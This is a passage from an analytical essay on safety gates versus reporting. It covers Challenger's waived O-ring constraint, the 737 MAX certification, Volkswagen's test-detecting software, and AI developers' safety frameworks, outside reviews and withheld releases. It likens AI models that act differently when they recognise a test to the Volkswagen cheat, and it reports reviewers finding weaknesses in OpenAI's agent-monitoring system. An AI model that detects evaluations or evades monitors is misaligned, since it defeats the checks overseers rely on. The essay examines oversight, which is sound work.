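| 51-F | July 29, 1985 | Hot gas reached a primary ring | No damage listed |
| 51-I | August 27, 1985 | Erosion | No damage listed |
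| 51-J | October 3, 1985 | No damage listed | No damage listed |
| 61-A | October 30, 1985 | Erosion | Gas passed two primary rings |
| 61-B | November 26, 1985 | Erosion, and gas passed a primary ring | No damage listed |
| 61-C | January 12, 1986 | Erosion, and gas passed a primary ring | Erosion |

This record is hard to reconcile with a rule that required sufficient reason to think the problem would not recur. Mulloy could answer that "the problem" was a primary ring that never sealed, and that a stronger leak check now ruled this out. But then the person who waives a condition also decides what counts as breaking it. Mulloy set the constraint, judged the evidence and signed the waivers. According to the Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident, three of the senior officials responsible for the launch knew about neither the constraint nor the waivers. NASA's rules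 required Marshall to report launch constraints to the next level of management, but it hadn't.

NASA made the leak check stricter to catch faulty seals, but this made damage to the rings from hot gas more common. Engineers tested the seals by pumping air into the space between the two rings. At low pressure, the putty that shielded the rings from hot gas could hide a faulty seal, so NASA raised the pressure. The air then blew holes in the putty, and jets of hot gas came through them at ignition. Damage to nozzle rings rose from 12% of flights to 56% after the first pressure increase and to 88% after the second. Each figure covers only a few flights, but Mulloy and an engineer at Morton Thiokol, the company that made the boosters, told the commission they had known of the connection.

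### The wrong joint, and a closed file

The constraint applied to the nozzle joint, but Challenger was lost because a field joint failed. Sally Ride, an astronaut on the commission, asked Mulloy why he had not put a constraint on the field joint at the same time, since engineers had used the same kind of erosion analysis for both joints and it had just proved badly wrong for the nozzle joint. Mulloy replied that the primary ring in a field joint had always sealed, even when it eroded, and that field joints were already getting the stronger leak check.

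Roger Boisjoly, an engineer at Thiokol, had reached Ride's conclusion six months before the accident. In a memo of July 31, 1985, he warned that if the same failure occurred in a field joint, it would be "a jump ball" whether the joint held, and that the crew could die. But a constraint on the field joint might not have saved the crew, because Mulloy could have waived it too.

In December 1985, the month before Challenger's last flight, NASA's Marshall Space Flight Center wanted to close problems in its tracking system that had been open for six months or more. Brian Russell of Thiokol wrote a request to close the O-ring problem, although his own task force was still looking for a solution. When the commission's chairman asked him why, he said, "Because I was asked to do it." On January 23, five days before the launch, the staff who ran the tracking system recorded the problem as closed.

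Mulloy testified that he had rejected Thiokol's request and that the closing entry was an error. He said the error kept the seals from coming up as an open constraint in Challenger's readiness review. This explanation is incomplete because the main review took place on January 15, eight days before the closing entry, although a December entry had already noted the request.

Release software for an AI model could fail in the same way if it checked only whether a problem was marked "open" or "closed". Someone closing old problems to tidy up the list could then accidentally unblock the release.

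### Did the right people know?

On the evening before Challenger's launch, Thiokol's engineers advised against launching with the O-rings below 53°F, the coldest temperature on any earlier flight. The forecast for the launch was about 26°F. According to Columbia Magazine's *How the Challenger Disaster Became a Case Study*, Thiokol's managers overruled the engineers under pressure from NASA. Stanley Reinartz, who managed shuttle projects at Marshall, decided not to tell the officials above him about the engineers' objection. The commission concluded that those officials, who approved the launch, would very probably not have done so if they had known everything.

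Even the people on the call saw no pattern, because they looked only at the temperatures of flights with damaged O-rings. The commission added the undamaged flights, whose data had also been available at the time, and found a clear pattern. O-rings were damaged on all four flights at 63°F or below, but on only three of the 20 at 66°F or above. If damage were unrelated to temperature, the four coldest of these 24 flights would all be among the seven damaged ones only about once in 300 times.

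The sociologist Diane Vaughan reached a different conclusion from the same archive. In *Theorizing disaster* (2004), she describes starting with the assumption that NASA's managers had broken their own rules. After working through more than 122,000 pages of documents, she decided that it was "mistake, not misconduct". In her account, a launch constraint at NASA meant an extra review before launch, not a halt. She describes a waiver as a signed record that the review had taken place, though members of the commission had understood "waive" to mean "ignore".

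Vaughan calls the underlying process the normalization of deviance. Engineers find damage that the design did not allow for and treat it as a sign of danger. They analyse it, decide how much is tolerable, and classify it as an acceptable risk. The shuttle flies again and returns safely, and the decision becomes a precedent for the next one. In 1984, Thiokol calculated that erosion could remove at most 0.090 inches of a ring, and a laboratory test showed that a ring still sealed after losing 0.095. That margin of about 5% was used to justify further flights. The engineers who opposed the Challenger launch had written the earlier assessments themselves, so nobody had to override them for the earlier flights to continue.

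The testimony supports Vaughan only in part. Mulloy described a constraint as something to address at the next review. But Russell thought it meant that a launch could not proceed until everyone agreed the problem was under control, and he didn't know this constraint existed. Marshall's written definition also required more than a review. So people inside the program understood the gate differently. Vaughan argues persuasively that Mulloy thought he was following procedure when he signed the waivers, but that doesn't excuse the failure to report the constraint to the level above.

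The dispute affects the choice between gates and reports. If the commission is right, better reporting to senior officials could have saved Challenger, but on Vaughan's account they would probably have treated the news as one more acceptable risk.

The loss of the shuttle Columbia in 2003 supports Vaughan's account. Columbia broke up on its return to Earth because a piece of foam from the fuel tank had damaged its wing during launch. After Challenger, NASA had improved its records of unexpected damage and let engineers take part in every level of the readiness review. Vaughan writes in *System Effects* that everyone at the agency knew about the foam, as they had about the O-rings, and that the readiness review ratified each decision to keep flying. Reviewers at the top depended on the project's own engineers for information, so the four-level formal review still rested on one group's analysis.

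Columbia shows that better information was not enough, but not that the full set of reforms would have failed, because NASA did not fully adopt them. The commission had also recommended a safety office with direct authority over all of NASA's safety staff. NASA created the office without that authority, and safety staff at each space centre still got their funding from the activities they were supposed to oversee. Vaughan worked on the staff of the Columbia inquiry, so its agreement with her is not independent confirmation.

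Reporting alone might not have done better than the constraint. On August 19, 1985, Marshall and Thiokol briefed NASA headquarters on every earlier case of O-ring erosion, called the seal critical, and advised that it was safe to continue flying. The flights continued. A report to the astronauts might have had more effect, because they had the most to lose from a bad waiver and no launch schedule to defend. But John Young, the head of the astronaut office, called the joint "the secret seal, which no one that we know knew about".

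### Boeing employees acting for the regulator

The FAA certified the first 737 MAX model on March 8, 2017, without a waiver, and airlines began flying it two months later. A Lion Air flight crashed in Indonesia in October 2018 and an Ethiopian Airlines flight in March 2019, killing 346 people in total. According to the House Transportation Committee's *Final Committee Report*, the MAX was the 12th variant of a plane that the FAA had first certified in 1967, but it had new flight-control software called the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS).

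MCAS could push the nose down without a command from the pilots. It relied on one of the plane's two angle-of-attack sensors, which measure the angle at which the wing meets the air, so one bad reading could trigger it. The FAA (2022) later listed safety issues that included this reliance on a single sensor, the way the system reset itself and repeated the command, and the extent of its control over the plane's trim.

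The FAA doesn't have enough staff to check every part of every aircraft, so it authorises manufacturers to do some of the work. At Boeing, selected employees reviewed the company's designs on the FAA's behalf while Boeing paid their salaries. After the crashes, an international panel of aviation authorities found that the FAA's "limited involvement" had left it with too little awareness of MCAS to assess Boeing's proposed certification work properly, according to AIN (2019), an aviation news service. The panel also found that Boeing had put "undue pressures" on some of the employees who acted for the FAA.

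The FAA also had poor information about the parts it did see. AviationPros' *International Regulator Report Slams Boeing, FAA Over 737 Max Design and Approval* reports the panel's finding that Boeing's technical description of MCAS did not fully describe when the system switched on or how far it could push the nose down. Lincoln Daily News' *FAA failed to properly review 737 MAX jet anti-stall system* adds that MCAS was never evaluated as a complete system in the certification documents. The documents were so long and fragmented that the panel found it hard to tell whether Boeing had fully shown compliance. The US Department of Transportation's Office of Inspector General concluded that the FAA did not fully understand Boeing's safety assessments of MCAS until after the first crash.

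Boeing also failed to classify MCAS as safety-critical and played down its novelty to avoid closer scrutiny and extra pilot training, according to the House report quoted by Good Morning America. A regulator that can't examine everything has to concentrate on what is new or dangerous, and the FAA depended on Boeing to identify that. An AI gate that requires fresh approval after a "material change", as *SAGE* does, would have the same weakness if the developer decides which changes are material.

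Boeing and the FAA both suggested that the 737 MAX's certification had complied with the regulations, and the DOT Office of Inspector General agreed that they had followed the established process. The House Transportation Committee called two crashes of a compliant airplane "clear evidence that the current regulatory system is fundamentally flawed". That goes somewhat too far, since one terrible approval can't show how well the FAA handles the rest, and the inspector general also noted the agency's excellent safety record. The committee's Democratic staff wrote the report without their Republican colleagues, but the inspector general and the international panel found much the same central facts about MCAS.

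The delegated gate for MCAS was not far from having no gate and letting Boeing declare the plane safe by itself, because Boeing designed the system, wrote the safety assessment and employed some of the people who reviewed it. The FAA's certificate may even have done harm that Boeing's own statement would not have. Aviation authorities elsewhere had long treated the FAA as the leader in their field, and they might have examined the plane more closely if they had known how little the FAA understood about MCAS. That is a guess, and it is a reason to tell other regulators what the FAA had checked itself rather than to abolish the certificate.

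The day before the Lion Air crash, the same aircraft flew to Jakarta with a faulty sensor, and MCAS repeatedly forced the pilots to fight for control. An extra pilot in the cockpit recognised what was going wrong, but the next crew had no such help. The FAA grounded the fleet only after a second crash, which shows that a regulator with the power to withdraw an approval must also recognise when there is a reason to use it.

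### What changed after the crashes

In December 2020 Congress passed the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act. It kept delegation but gave the FAA a say in which company employees may act on its behalf, and required manufacturers to disclose safety-critical information about systems like MCAS. The Act repaired the gate rather than replacing it with reporting, though much of the repair consists of better reporting to the FAA.

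The inspector general made 14 recommendations, and the FAA accepted all of them. Two are still listed as open. One of these would update the rule on changes to existing aircraft so that it deals properly with new technology. An old design with new software had exposed this weakness in the rule.

After the crashes, and before the MAX could fly again, the FAA used simulators to test how quickly pilots reacted when MCAS failed. Staff of the Senate Commerce Committee, prompted by whistleblowers, concluded that Boeing had inappropriately influenced those tests. If they are right, Boeing tried to shape the results needed to return the plane to service even while it was under several investigations, and intense public attention is a poor substitute for a tester who controls the test.

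The FAA's checks on how Boeing builds its planes also remained weak. The DOT Office of Inspector General's *FAA's Oversight Processes for Identifying and Resolving Boeing Production Issues* (2024) judged those processes "not effective". Production is separate from design certification, so this doesn't show that the 2020 law failed, but it does suggest that a regulator can reform one gate and leave a related one weak.

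### Software that recognised the test

Volkswagen found a way to pass emissions tests without having to influence a tester each time. In September 2015 the company admitted that software in its diesel cars could detect the conditions of an official test. The software ran the pollution controls fully during the test and cut them back on the road, where the cars gave off far more nitrogen oxides than the law allowed.

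The laboratories that tested Volkswagen's cars recorded real readings, unlike the auditors in Gujarat. More independent testers would not have helped, nor would a second laboratory repeating the same procedure. The fraud came to light because researchers at West Virginia University used portable instruments to measure emissions while driving cars on ordinary roads.

A rule that only required Volkswagen to report its emissions would have worked no better, because the company could have published the same laboratory results. The public was protected by a measurement that the software was not designed to detect. The person who made it didn't need the power to stop sales, but regulators needed that power afterwards to make Volkswagen deal with the cars. AI models that behave differently when they recognise a test pose the same problem, even if nobody programmed them to behave that way.

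### Gates that held

Every case so far comes from a failure large enough to be investigated, but NASA's gates sometimes worked. Vaughan notes that the agency always halted flights to fix problems that posed a clear threat, such as a cracked fuel duct in a main engine. NASA continued to fly despite the O-ring and foam problems because the evidence about them was ambiguous and the shuttle kept returning safely. That suggests a gate is most reliable when the danger is obvious, which is also when a developer would be most likely to stop without one.

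If Mulloy had refused to waive the constraint in July 1985, the shuttle would have been grounded for months, possibly years, while engineers redesigned the joint. Satellite owners would have complained about the delay, and some engineers would have pointed out that the secondary ring had held. No commission would have met to find out whether he was right. In the hospital trial of blocked prescriptions, too, the delays were visible but the benefits were not.

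Learning how dangerous waivers usually are would require a list of every constraint, including those that engineers resolved and those that managers waived without harm. Vaughan found that more than 700 shuttle parts were in the same top risk category as the booster joint, but inquiries have examined only a few of them closely. An AI regulator could keep a list of constraints from the start, recording who signed each waiver, what they expected to happen and what happened. A similar list for the shuttle would have shown erosion returning to the nozzle joint by the second waived flight, five months before the Challenger accident.

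## What AI developers promised, reported and did

At NASA, Lawrence Mulloy set the launch constraint, judged the evidence about it and signed the waivers. AI developers likewise write their own frontier safety frameworks, decide whether their models meet them, and can rewrite the frameworks. Anthropic's framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy, was a hard gate on paper in 2023, but since February 2026 it has mostly been a commitment to report.

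### Conditions for a release

The first version of Anthropic's policy set out the safeguards that each level of model capability would need. Anthropic would pause development and deployment if it couldn't put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next level, according to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI policy research organisation GovAI. This pledge remained in place until early 2026. In its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025), Anthropic still committed "not to train or deploy models capable of causing catastrophic harm" without measures to keep the risk at a level the company itself judged acceptable.

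OpenAI's Preparedness Framework has two thresholds, High and Critical, and a model that reaches either triggers a response. According to The Decoder, OpenAI writes one report on what a model can do and another on how well the safeguards work, and both inform its decision on whether to deploy. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a forum post on the 2025 version, argues that it "isn't much of a commitment" because it says so little about the level of assurance OpenAI needs. It adds that OpenAI had not yet worked out how to respond to a model at the Critical level. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reports that OpenAI said in August 2026 that it was rewriting the framework. By then, OpenAI had determined that its unreleased Astra system might have reached the Critical level for cyberattacks.

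The 2025 framework also says OpenAI "may adjust" its requirements if another developer "releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards". Critics objected to that clause, Fortune (2025) reported, but OpenAI attached four conditions to it. OpenAI would first confirm that the risks had really changed, announce the adjustment publicly, assess that the adjustment did not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, and keep its safeguards "at a level more protective", presumably than the competitor's.

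The clause has some logic. In the earlier worked example, a gate did better than reporting when the loss avoided by stopping a dangerous release was more than 2.7 times the loss from delaying a safe one. Suppose the ratio is 20, so the gate is clearly better. If a rival's equally dangerous model is already available and would do 90% of the same harm, stopping a second model avoids only a tenth as much loss. The ratio falls to 2, and the gate does worse than reporting. But every developer can make this argument about the others, so the least careful company could set the standard for the rest.

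### Who decides, and who can change the rule

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), in effect from July 8, gives the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who runs the policy, the final decision on whether the company's risk assessment is adequate and whether to go ahead with development or deployment. The board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate oversight body, learn of the decision afterwards. They must explicitly approve it only when a major part of the case for going ahead is that other companies' models already create much of the risk.

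The chief executive and the officer also propose changes to the policy. The board approves them after consulting the Trust, and Anthropic can publish the new version on the day it takes effect.

The officer interprets the policy, approves releases under it, proposes amendments to it and receives reports of violations. The role is uncomfortably close to Mulloy's. The current officer, Sam McCandlish, is also a co-founder of the company, according to NDTV's *Anthropic Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls*.

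Anthropic has some protections that the shuttle program lacked. At least 200 employees must receive the complete, unredacted version of each risk report. Staff can report a suspected breach anonymously to an executive who doesn't work for the officer. If the complaint concerns the officer's own conduct, they must also be able to send it to a board member. Anthropic also promises not to use non-disparagement agreements to stop employees raising safety concerns in public. The officials who approved Challenger's last launch never heard about the constraint. Keeping a similar secret at Anthropic would mean hiding it from the 200 or more employees who receive the risk report, though none of them can block a release.

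### Why Anthropic dropped its pledge to pause

Version 3.0, which took effect on February 24, 2026, was a complete rewrite. Anthropic dropped its commitment to hold back a model whenever its own safeguards were inadequate. Its main reason was that the danger to the world depends on what every developer does. Anthropic argues that if one company pauses while others continue with weak protections, those others will set the pace and the company that paused will lose its ability to do safety research. Anthropic admits that this situation "has not yet arisen" but considers it likely enough to prepare for.

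Anthropic also said that the old policy had only partly worked as an example to others. The Indian Express' *Anthropic revises AI safety pledge as competition heats up* reports that the company had hoped such policies would become industry standards or shape legislation. According to the blogger Zvi's summary of the company's review in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Anthropic had built stronger safeguards, and OpenAI and Google DeepMind had written their own frameworks. But the policy had not produced agreement on how dangerous any particular model was, and governments had acted slowly.

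A gate based on a capability threshold also works poorly if nobody can tell whether a model has crossed it. On February 10, two weeks before the rewrite, Anthropic determined that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed a threshold for automating AI research. It added that ruling this out with confidence was "becoming increasingly difficult" and relied on more subjective judgement than it would like. Anthropic responded in version 3.0 by dropping fixed lists of future safeguards and asking for a "strong argument" that the risk is contained.

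Anthropic replaced the pledge with a commitment to publish two kinds of document. Every three to six months it publishes a Risk Report, which covers what its models can do, what protects against misuse, and whether the benefits justify the remaining risk. It also publishes a Frontier Safety Roadmap, which sets goals for its safety work.

Some promises to delay remain, but they depend on what Anthropic knows about its competitors. Here, a "highly capable" model is one that crosses the threshold for automating AI research.

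| Situation | Anthropic's promise in version 3.4 |
|---|---|
| Anthropic has or will soon have a highly capable model, with clear evidence that no competitor soon will | Delay until it has a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, or no longer has a significant lead |
| Strong evidence that every competitor with such a model, or about to have one, can make that argument | Match or exceed their reduction of risk, and delay until it does |
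| Strong evidence that a competitor has a much better safeguard, which Anthropic could adopt at similar cost | Make a significant effort to match it, without necessarily delaying |

The table leaves out the case that Anthropic used to justify the change, in which several developers are close together and at least one has weak safeguards. Anthropic has not promised to delay in that case. It says it would still strongly consider pausing, and it has kept the freedom to pause in any circumstances.

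OpenAI's clause and Anthropic's table address the same worry about competitors, but they differ when the evidence about those competitors is unclear. OpenAI can relax its requirements only after confirming that a rival has released something dangerous, so unclear evidence leaves them in force. Anthropic's promise to delay applies only if it has strong evidence that its rivals are behind or are being careful, which means it can proceed when in doubt. Such doubt will be common because developers keep most of their research secret, and Anthropic accepts that it often won't have enough information to tell which situation it is in.

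The invented developer with 60 of its 200 attempts still to run would face different rules under the two versions of Anthropic's policy. Version 2.2 required a model that needed the stronger safeguards to pass intensive adversarial testing before general release, so an unfinished test was a reason to wait. In version 3.4, Anthropic promises to maintain protections at least as strong as before. But if the developer's last Risk Report had described 200 attempts as its normal practice, it could either finish all 200 or release on Tuesday and report the deviation, generally in its next Risk Report, which could be months later.

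### The critics' answer

Zvi credits Anthropic with announcing the change before it broke the old rule. He mainly objects that people had relied on the promise, some of them in making important decisions, and that withdrawing it makes the next commitment harder to trust, whether it comes from Anthropic or from a rival in a future agreement to slow down. Holden Karnofsky, who argued for the change, replies that specific commitments were a mistake in the first place and that public goals are better. Zvi notes that Karnofsky was not at Anthropic when it made those commitments.

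In a second post under the same title, Zvi calls the new version "a plan of action, not a set of commitments", since Anthropic can change it at any time. He also cites the commentator Peter Wildeford, who proposes that if Anthropic doesn't meet the standards it recommends for the whole industry, at least while it is ahead, its experiment in governing itself has largely failed.

Anthropic reasonably argues that a pause by one company can be worth little if equally dangerous models are available elsewhere. But that isn't a reason to drop the pledge before such models are available. Anthropic could have kept it and added a waiver for that case, as OpenAI did. The same argument also supports a gate that binds every developer at once, and Anthropic more or less agrees. It writes that the best way to carry out its recommendations is for third parties to decide which developers must argue that their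 systems are safe and whether those arguments are good enough.

### Nine versions of one policy

The changelog shows which way the policy has moved since 2023. The sorting below is approximate, because a more flexible rule can also be a better one.

| Version | Looser | Stricter or clearer |
|---|---|---|
| 2.0, October 2024 | Full evaluations at least every six months instead of three; fewer fixed testing methods | A threshold for AI research; Anthropic must argue that a model is well below each threshold |
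| 2.1, March 2025 | No duty to define tests for the next safety level in advance | A new threshold for help to state weapons programs |
| 2.2, May 2025 | Security standard excludes more kinds of insider | – |
| 3.0, February 2026 | Pledge to pause removed | Regular Risk Reports and a public roadmap |
| 3.1, April 2026 | – | A clearer definition of the AI research threshold |
| 3.2, April 2026 | – | The Trust can demand outside review and must approve the reviewers |
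| 3.3, May 2026 | Revised threshold for new biological and chemical weapons, in a direction the changelog does not state | – |
| 3.4, July 2026 | Narrower AI research threshold; fewer staff guaranteed the complete Risk Report | Anthropic must disclose that it has made redactions |

Overall, the conditions on training and release became looser, while the duties to report and accept review became stricter. Anthropic had reasons for the individual changes. For example, it narrowed the security standard in 2025 because it thought stolen weights were less likely to lead to a biological attack than a jailbreak that many users could share.

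The company has also published a list of its own failures. In October 2024, Anthropic reported four ways in which it had fallen short of the first version:

- It finished its latest evaluations three days after the three-month limit.
- It replaced the policy's placeholder tests of autonomy without updating the policy, which one reading of the text required.
- Some evaluations left out basic techniques for bringing out a model's full abilities.
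- In one domain, the evaluations were not designed to establish the safety margin that the policy described.

Anthropic judged that none of this created more than minimal risk, and it may well be right. By its account, the three extra days produced better tests. It changed its practice for only one of the four problems, the omitted techniques, by tracking such gaps. For the other three it changed or clarified the policy, including by doubling the interval it had overrun. Similarly, some of the cancer drug trials in the FDA's record counted as on time only because someone had moved the deadline. One of the two lessons Anthropic drew from the episode was that its policies needed more flexibility.

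Anthropic's disclosures are a point in favour of reporting, because outsiders would probably never have learned about the late evaluations or the missing techniques without them. But Anthropic chose what to look for, so the list shows only the breaches it found and was willing to publish.

### Goals the company grades itself

Anthropic hopes its roadmap will be a "forcing function" for difficult safety work, but it isn't one in Norman's sense, because missing a goal doesn't prevent the next release. The company describes the goals as public targets "against which we will openly grade our progress". It can revise them, but says it will try not to make them easier just because it has missed them.

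In February 2026 Anthropic set a goal of having, by January 1, 2027, an internal method for getting round its biological and chemical weapons safeguards. The method had to be at least as good as all the participants in its bug bounty, a program that pays outsiders for finding ways past its safeguards. Anthropic built an automated system and compared it with bounties that ran from April 20 to September 11, according to its *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates*. It declared the goal complete on October 6, almost three months early.

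The goal was specific and had a deadline and a comparison group, which made it much better than a vague promise to improve testing. But Anthropic chose the goal, ran the comparison and judged the result in its own report. An outside team could check the reported success by repeating the comparison at fairly low cost.

### What scores of company frameworks measure

Outside researchers have scored what developers publish. Twelve frameworks received low marks in 2025, but the researchers were grading documents, so the marks don't establish that developers widely failed to act safely. A developer that protects its model weights well and publishes nothing about it can score as badly as one that leaves them exposed. Withholding some details is defensible because a full account of the defences would help a thief, but it may also conceal weak protection, and readers can't tell from the score which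 is the case.

Conversely, a scoring system that rewards disclosure could raise a company's score when it replaces a one-sentence promise to stop with a long public report on its risks, reviewers and decision-makers, even though nothing now requires it to hold a model back. Anthropic's policy changed in roughly this way in February 2026. Checking whether developers do what they say requires comparing their documents with events inside the company, and a few disputes show how hard that is for outsiders.

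### Shorter tests and separate documents

In April 2025, around the time OpenAI revised its framework, The Decoder noted reports that the company had greatly shortened its safety testing since it released GPT-4. Shorter testing could mean that OpenAI had become careless or that its tools had become faster. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* points out that the framework says hardly anything about the evaluations themselves. Without a rule on how long tests must last, it is hard to call shorter testing a breach, whatever the reason for it.

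According to Fortune, the same revision stopped requiring OpenAI to test whether a model could spread disinformation and undermine democracy, and made that testing voluntary. OpenAI can now skip the test without violating its own framework.

California's SB 53 may not settle such disputes by giving the published promises legal force, because the two companies have split their promises between documents. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* (OpenAI, 2026), published on May 28, 2026, explains how the company's practices fit SB 53 and the EU's code of practice. The company's own approach to severe risks remains in its Preparedness Framework, which can go beyond the law and define catastrophic risk differently. Anthropic similarly deals with SB 53's definitions in separate compliance documents and calls its Responsible Scaling Policy voluntary.

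The split makes sense because a legal text needs fixed definitions, while a company wants to revise its own rules as it learns. But a critic who thinks a developer has broken a promise first has to find out which document contains it. If the promise appears only in the voluntary document, breaking it may damage the company's reputation without giving California's officials anything to enforce.

### Has Anthropic crossed its own threshold?

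The best-documented dispute concerns the threshold for automating AI research. Under Version 3.4, Anthropic reaches this threshold if its models can replace all its research scientists and engineers at competitive cost, or if it observes or expects AI capabilities to improve at twice the normal rate, with AI plausibly responsible for much of the increase.

Twice the rate means as much progress in one year as would normally take two. Anthropic gives an example in which computing power and the efficiency of algorithms each grow threefold in a normal year, for a combined ninefold gain (3 × 3). Two such years give an 81-fold gain (9 × 9), so a company would have to achieve about that much in one year. The new rate must be double both the rate Anthropic would otherwise expect and the fastest sustained rate it saw before AI contributed significantly.

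In July 2026 Anthropic narrowed the definition further. Under version 3.4, the threshold is met only if overall progress speeds up. Suppose that progress would have slowed to a threefold yearly gain without AI's help, but that AI kept it at ninefold. AI would have doubled the rate of progress, since two years of threefold gains also give ninefold, but the threshold would not be met. Anthropic explains that it wants to detect the start of runaway improvement, which steady progress does not indicate. The explanation is reasonable, but the company changed the definition while its models were approaching the threshold.

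METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) appeared on November 5. METR agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had on July 15 was low, but found it plausible that they had already crossed the threshold. According to Zvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, METR's best estimate was that Anthropic's capabilities were improving about twice as fast as before, with a range of roughly 1.3 to 3 times. The threshold is 2, well inside that range, so the estimate doesn't show whether it was crossed. Ajeya Cotra of METR went further than the official review and wrote that the threshold seemed to have been crossed already.

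Five days later, Anthropic told investors in a stock market filing that it had met the threshold. The filing, quoted in *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026), bases this on "what we expect from future models and our overall rate of progress", and not on current models. The day before, the company had published a system card for Claude Mythos 5.2 saying, with some uncertainty, that it did not consider this model to have met the threshold. Zinner notes that the two statements can both be true, because the filing is about the company's future and the system card is about a single model.

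The difference could still matter. Version 3.4 requires outside review when a Risk Report contains significant redactions and covers a "highly capable" model, which it defines as one that Anthropic concludes has crossed the threshold. If the company as a whole has crossed it but no existing model has, a literal reader could argue that outside review is not yet required. Anthropic has invited reviewers anyway, and Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* reports that the company paused the general release of new advanced models on November 30. Anthropic has so far been more cautious than the letter of its policy requires, which is reassuring about its present managers but also shows that its decisions depend little on the policy itself.

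### What outside reviewers could see

METR has reviewed several of Anthropic's reports, and in summer 2026 it worked with Redwood Research, another safety nonprofit, on a trial review at OpenAI. The reviewers' access and freedom to publish varied widely.

| Review or arrangement | What reviewers could see | Company's control over publication |
|---|---|---|
| METR and Redwood at OpenAI, July 21 to August 11 | Internal code, documents and some technical staff, on the premises | Only a broad public summary; OpenAI could redact it, and reviewers could not disclose the redactions |
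| METR on misaligned models at Anthropic, October 20 | Anthropic's internal Risk Report and nothing else | Anthropic could veto the review or redact any of it |
| METR on automated research at Anthropic, November 5 | A private version of the report, internal data and staff interviews | Anthropic could redact non-public information; METR could disclose that it had |
| METR staff based at Anthropic, from October | Tools and systems similar to those of Anthropic's own risk assessors | No prior approval; redactions limited to a few categories |

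METR and Redwood each sent one researcher to OpenAI, where they used the company's devices under escort. They found several new weaknesses in the system that monitors OpenAI's AI agents, according to CNA's *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review*. OpenAI received a 61-page report. It said that it had fixed every weakness affecting the safeguards it had in use and that the findings had helped it strengthen them, but METR and Redwood had not verified the repairs. The review is the clearest example so far of observed compliance differing from what a company's own documents would suggest.

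Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, describe their work for METR as relatively lightweight. Anthropic made no redactions, and the reviewers changed none of their conclusions after its feedback. But a reviewer who sees only a company's report can test only whether the argument holds together. Checking the facts in it requires access to the underlying records.

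The November review went much deeper. METR received internal data from Anthropic over about 11 weeks and interviewed employees, NDTV reports. Anthropic's redactions then prevented METR from publishing its more detailed estimates. In a reply reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), McCandlish concedes that "we redacted a lot" and that this makes METR's work harder to check. He argues that the details were commercially sensitive and would show other developers how to go faster, increasing the risk METR was worried about. His argument is plausible, but readers outside the two organisations can't judge it without the redacted material.

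METR is funded by donations and takes no fee for these reviews, so it avoids the worst problem of the Gujarat auditors, who depended on the factories they audited for their income. But the companies it reviews still give it access to their models and free use of them, and a company that disliked a review could invite someone else next time. Under its policy, Anthropic selects the reviewers with the Trust's approval, whereas the Gujarat reform assigned auditors at random and re-checked their work.

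The arrangement that began in October is an improvement. CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models* reports that Anthropic has given six METR employees laptops, office space and access to internal systems, and that they can publish without the company's approval. Anthropic may remove material such as customer data, legally privileged information and certain details of model architecture. UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access*, which relays a TechCrunch article, reports that METR can say publicly whether it thinks a removal was justified. By contrast, SecureBio, a nonprofit that reviews biological risks, needs Anthropic's permission to publish.

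Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) says evaluators should hold no equity in the company they assess. UA.News reports that Anthropic has compared the arrangement to the inspectors whom regulators station permanently in large banks. The comparison fits the evaluators' access but overstates their power, because a bank inspector works for a regulator that can order the bank to stop, while METR can only publish what it finds.

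Anthropic has also promised to commission a separate outside review about once a year to check whether it followed the main procedures in its policy. That review would cover "procedural compliance, not substantive outcomes". Reviewers could confirm that the right people approved a Risk Report and sent it to the board, but they would not judge whether those people should have approved it.

A review that finishes after a release can't delay it, however well informed the review is. METR published its conclusions about Anthropic's July 15 models 113 days later, after the company had released newer ones, including Claude Opus 5.5. Under version 3.4, outside reviewers receive a Risk Report within a week of the board receiving it and have 30 days to comment. Anthropic doesn't tie these reports to particular releases. It says it will try to have the full review finished before the board and the Trust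 consider a report, and that it may later require this.

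## AI releases that were held back, restricted or withdrawn

In 2026, developers and the US government held back, restricted or withdrew at least six AI releases. The developer decided alone in four cases, and in the other two the government gave an order or made a request. METR can publish what it finds at Anthropic but can't hold up a release.

| Release in 2026 | What most users couldn't get | Condition written beforehand | Who judged | Who could stop it |
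|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview | The model | Executives' discretion | Anthropic | Anthropic |
| Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 | Either model | No published standard | US government | US government |
| GPT-5.6 | The model, at first | No published standard | US government | OpenAI, at the government's request |
| GPT-6 Astra | Its strongest cyber functions | Public threshold | OpenAI | OpenAI |
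| GPT-6.1 Astra | The model | Internal standard | OpenAI | OpenAI |
| Anthropic's newest models in November | The models | Internal standard | Anthropic | Anthropic |

### Claude Mythos Preview

In April, Anthropic released Claude Mythos Preview only to selected partners because of its cybersecurity risks. *The White House Wants to Vet AI Models* (Hatheway, 2026) treats this as a decision left to a few executives. In February, two months before the restricted release, Anthropic had dropped its pledge to hold back inadequately protected models.

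Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, later wrote that the company had held Mythos back from February to June and probably given up "a significant chunk of a several-month model lead". The quotation comes from Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, a blog post critical of the company. Outsiders can't check Amodei's estimate because competitors also keep their unreleased models secret.

The partners got a head start like the one Gans models for a bank and an attacker. This head start protects other people only if the partners repair flaws before attackers get a similar model from someone else. Organisations outside the group had to wait for both the protection and the model.

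### The export order against Fable 5 and Mythos 5

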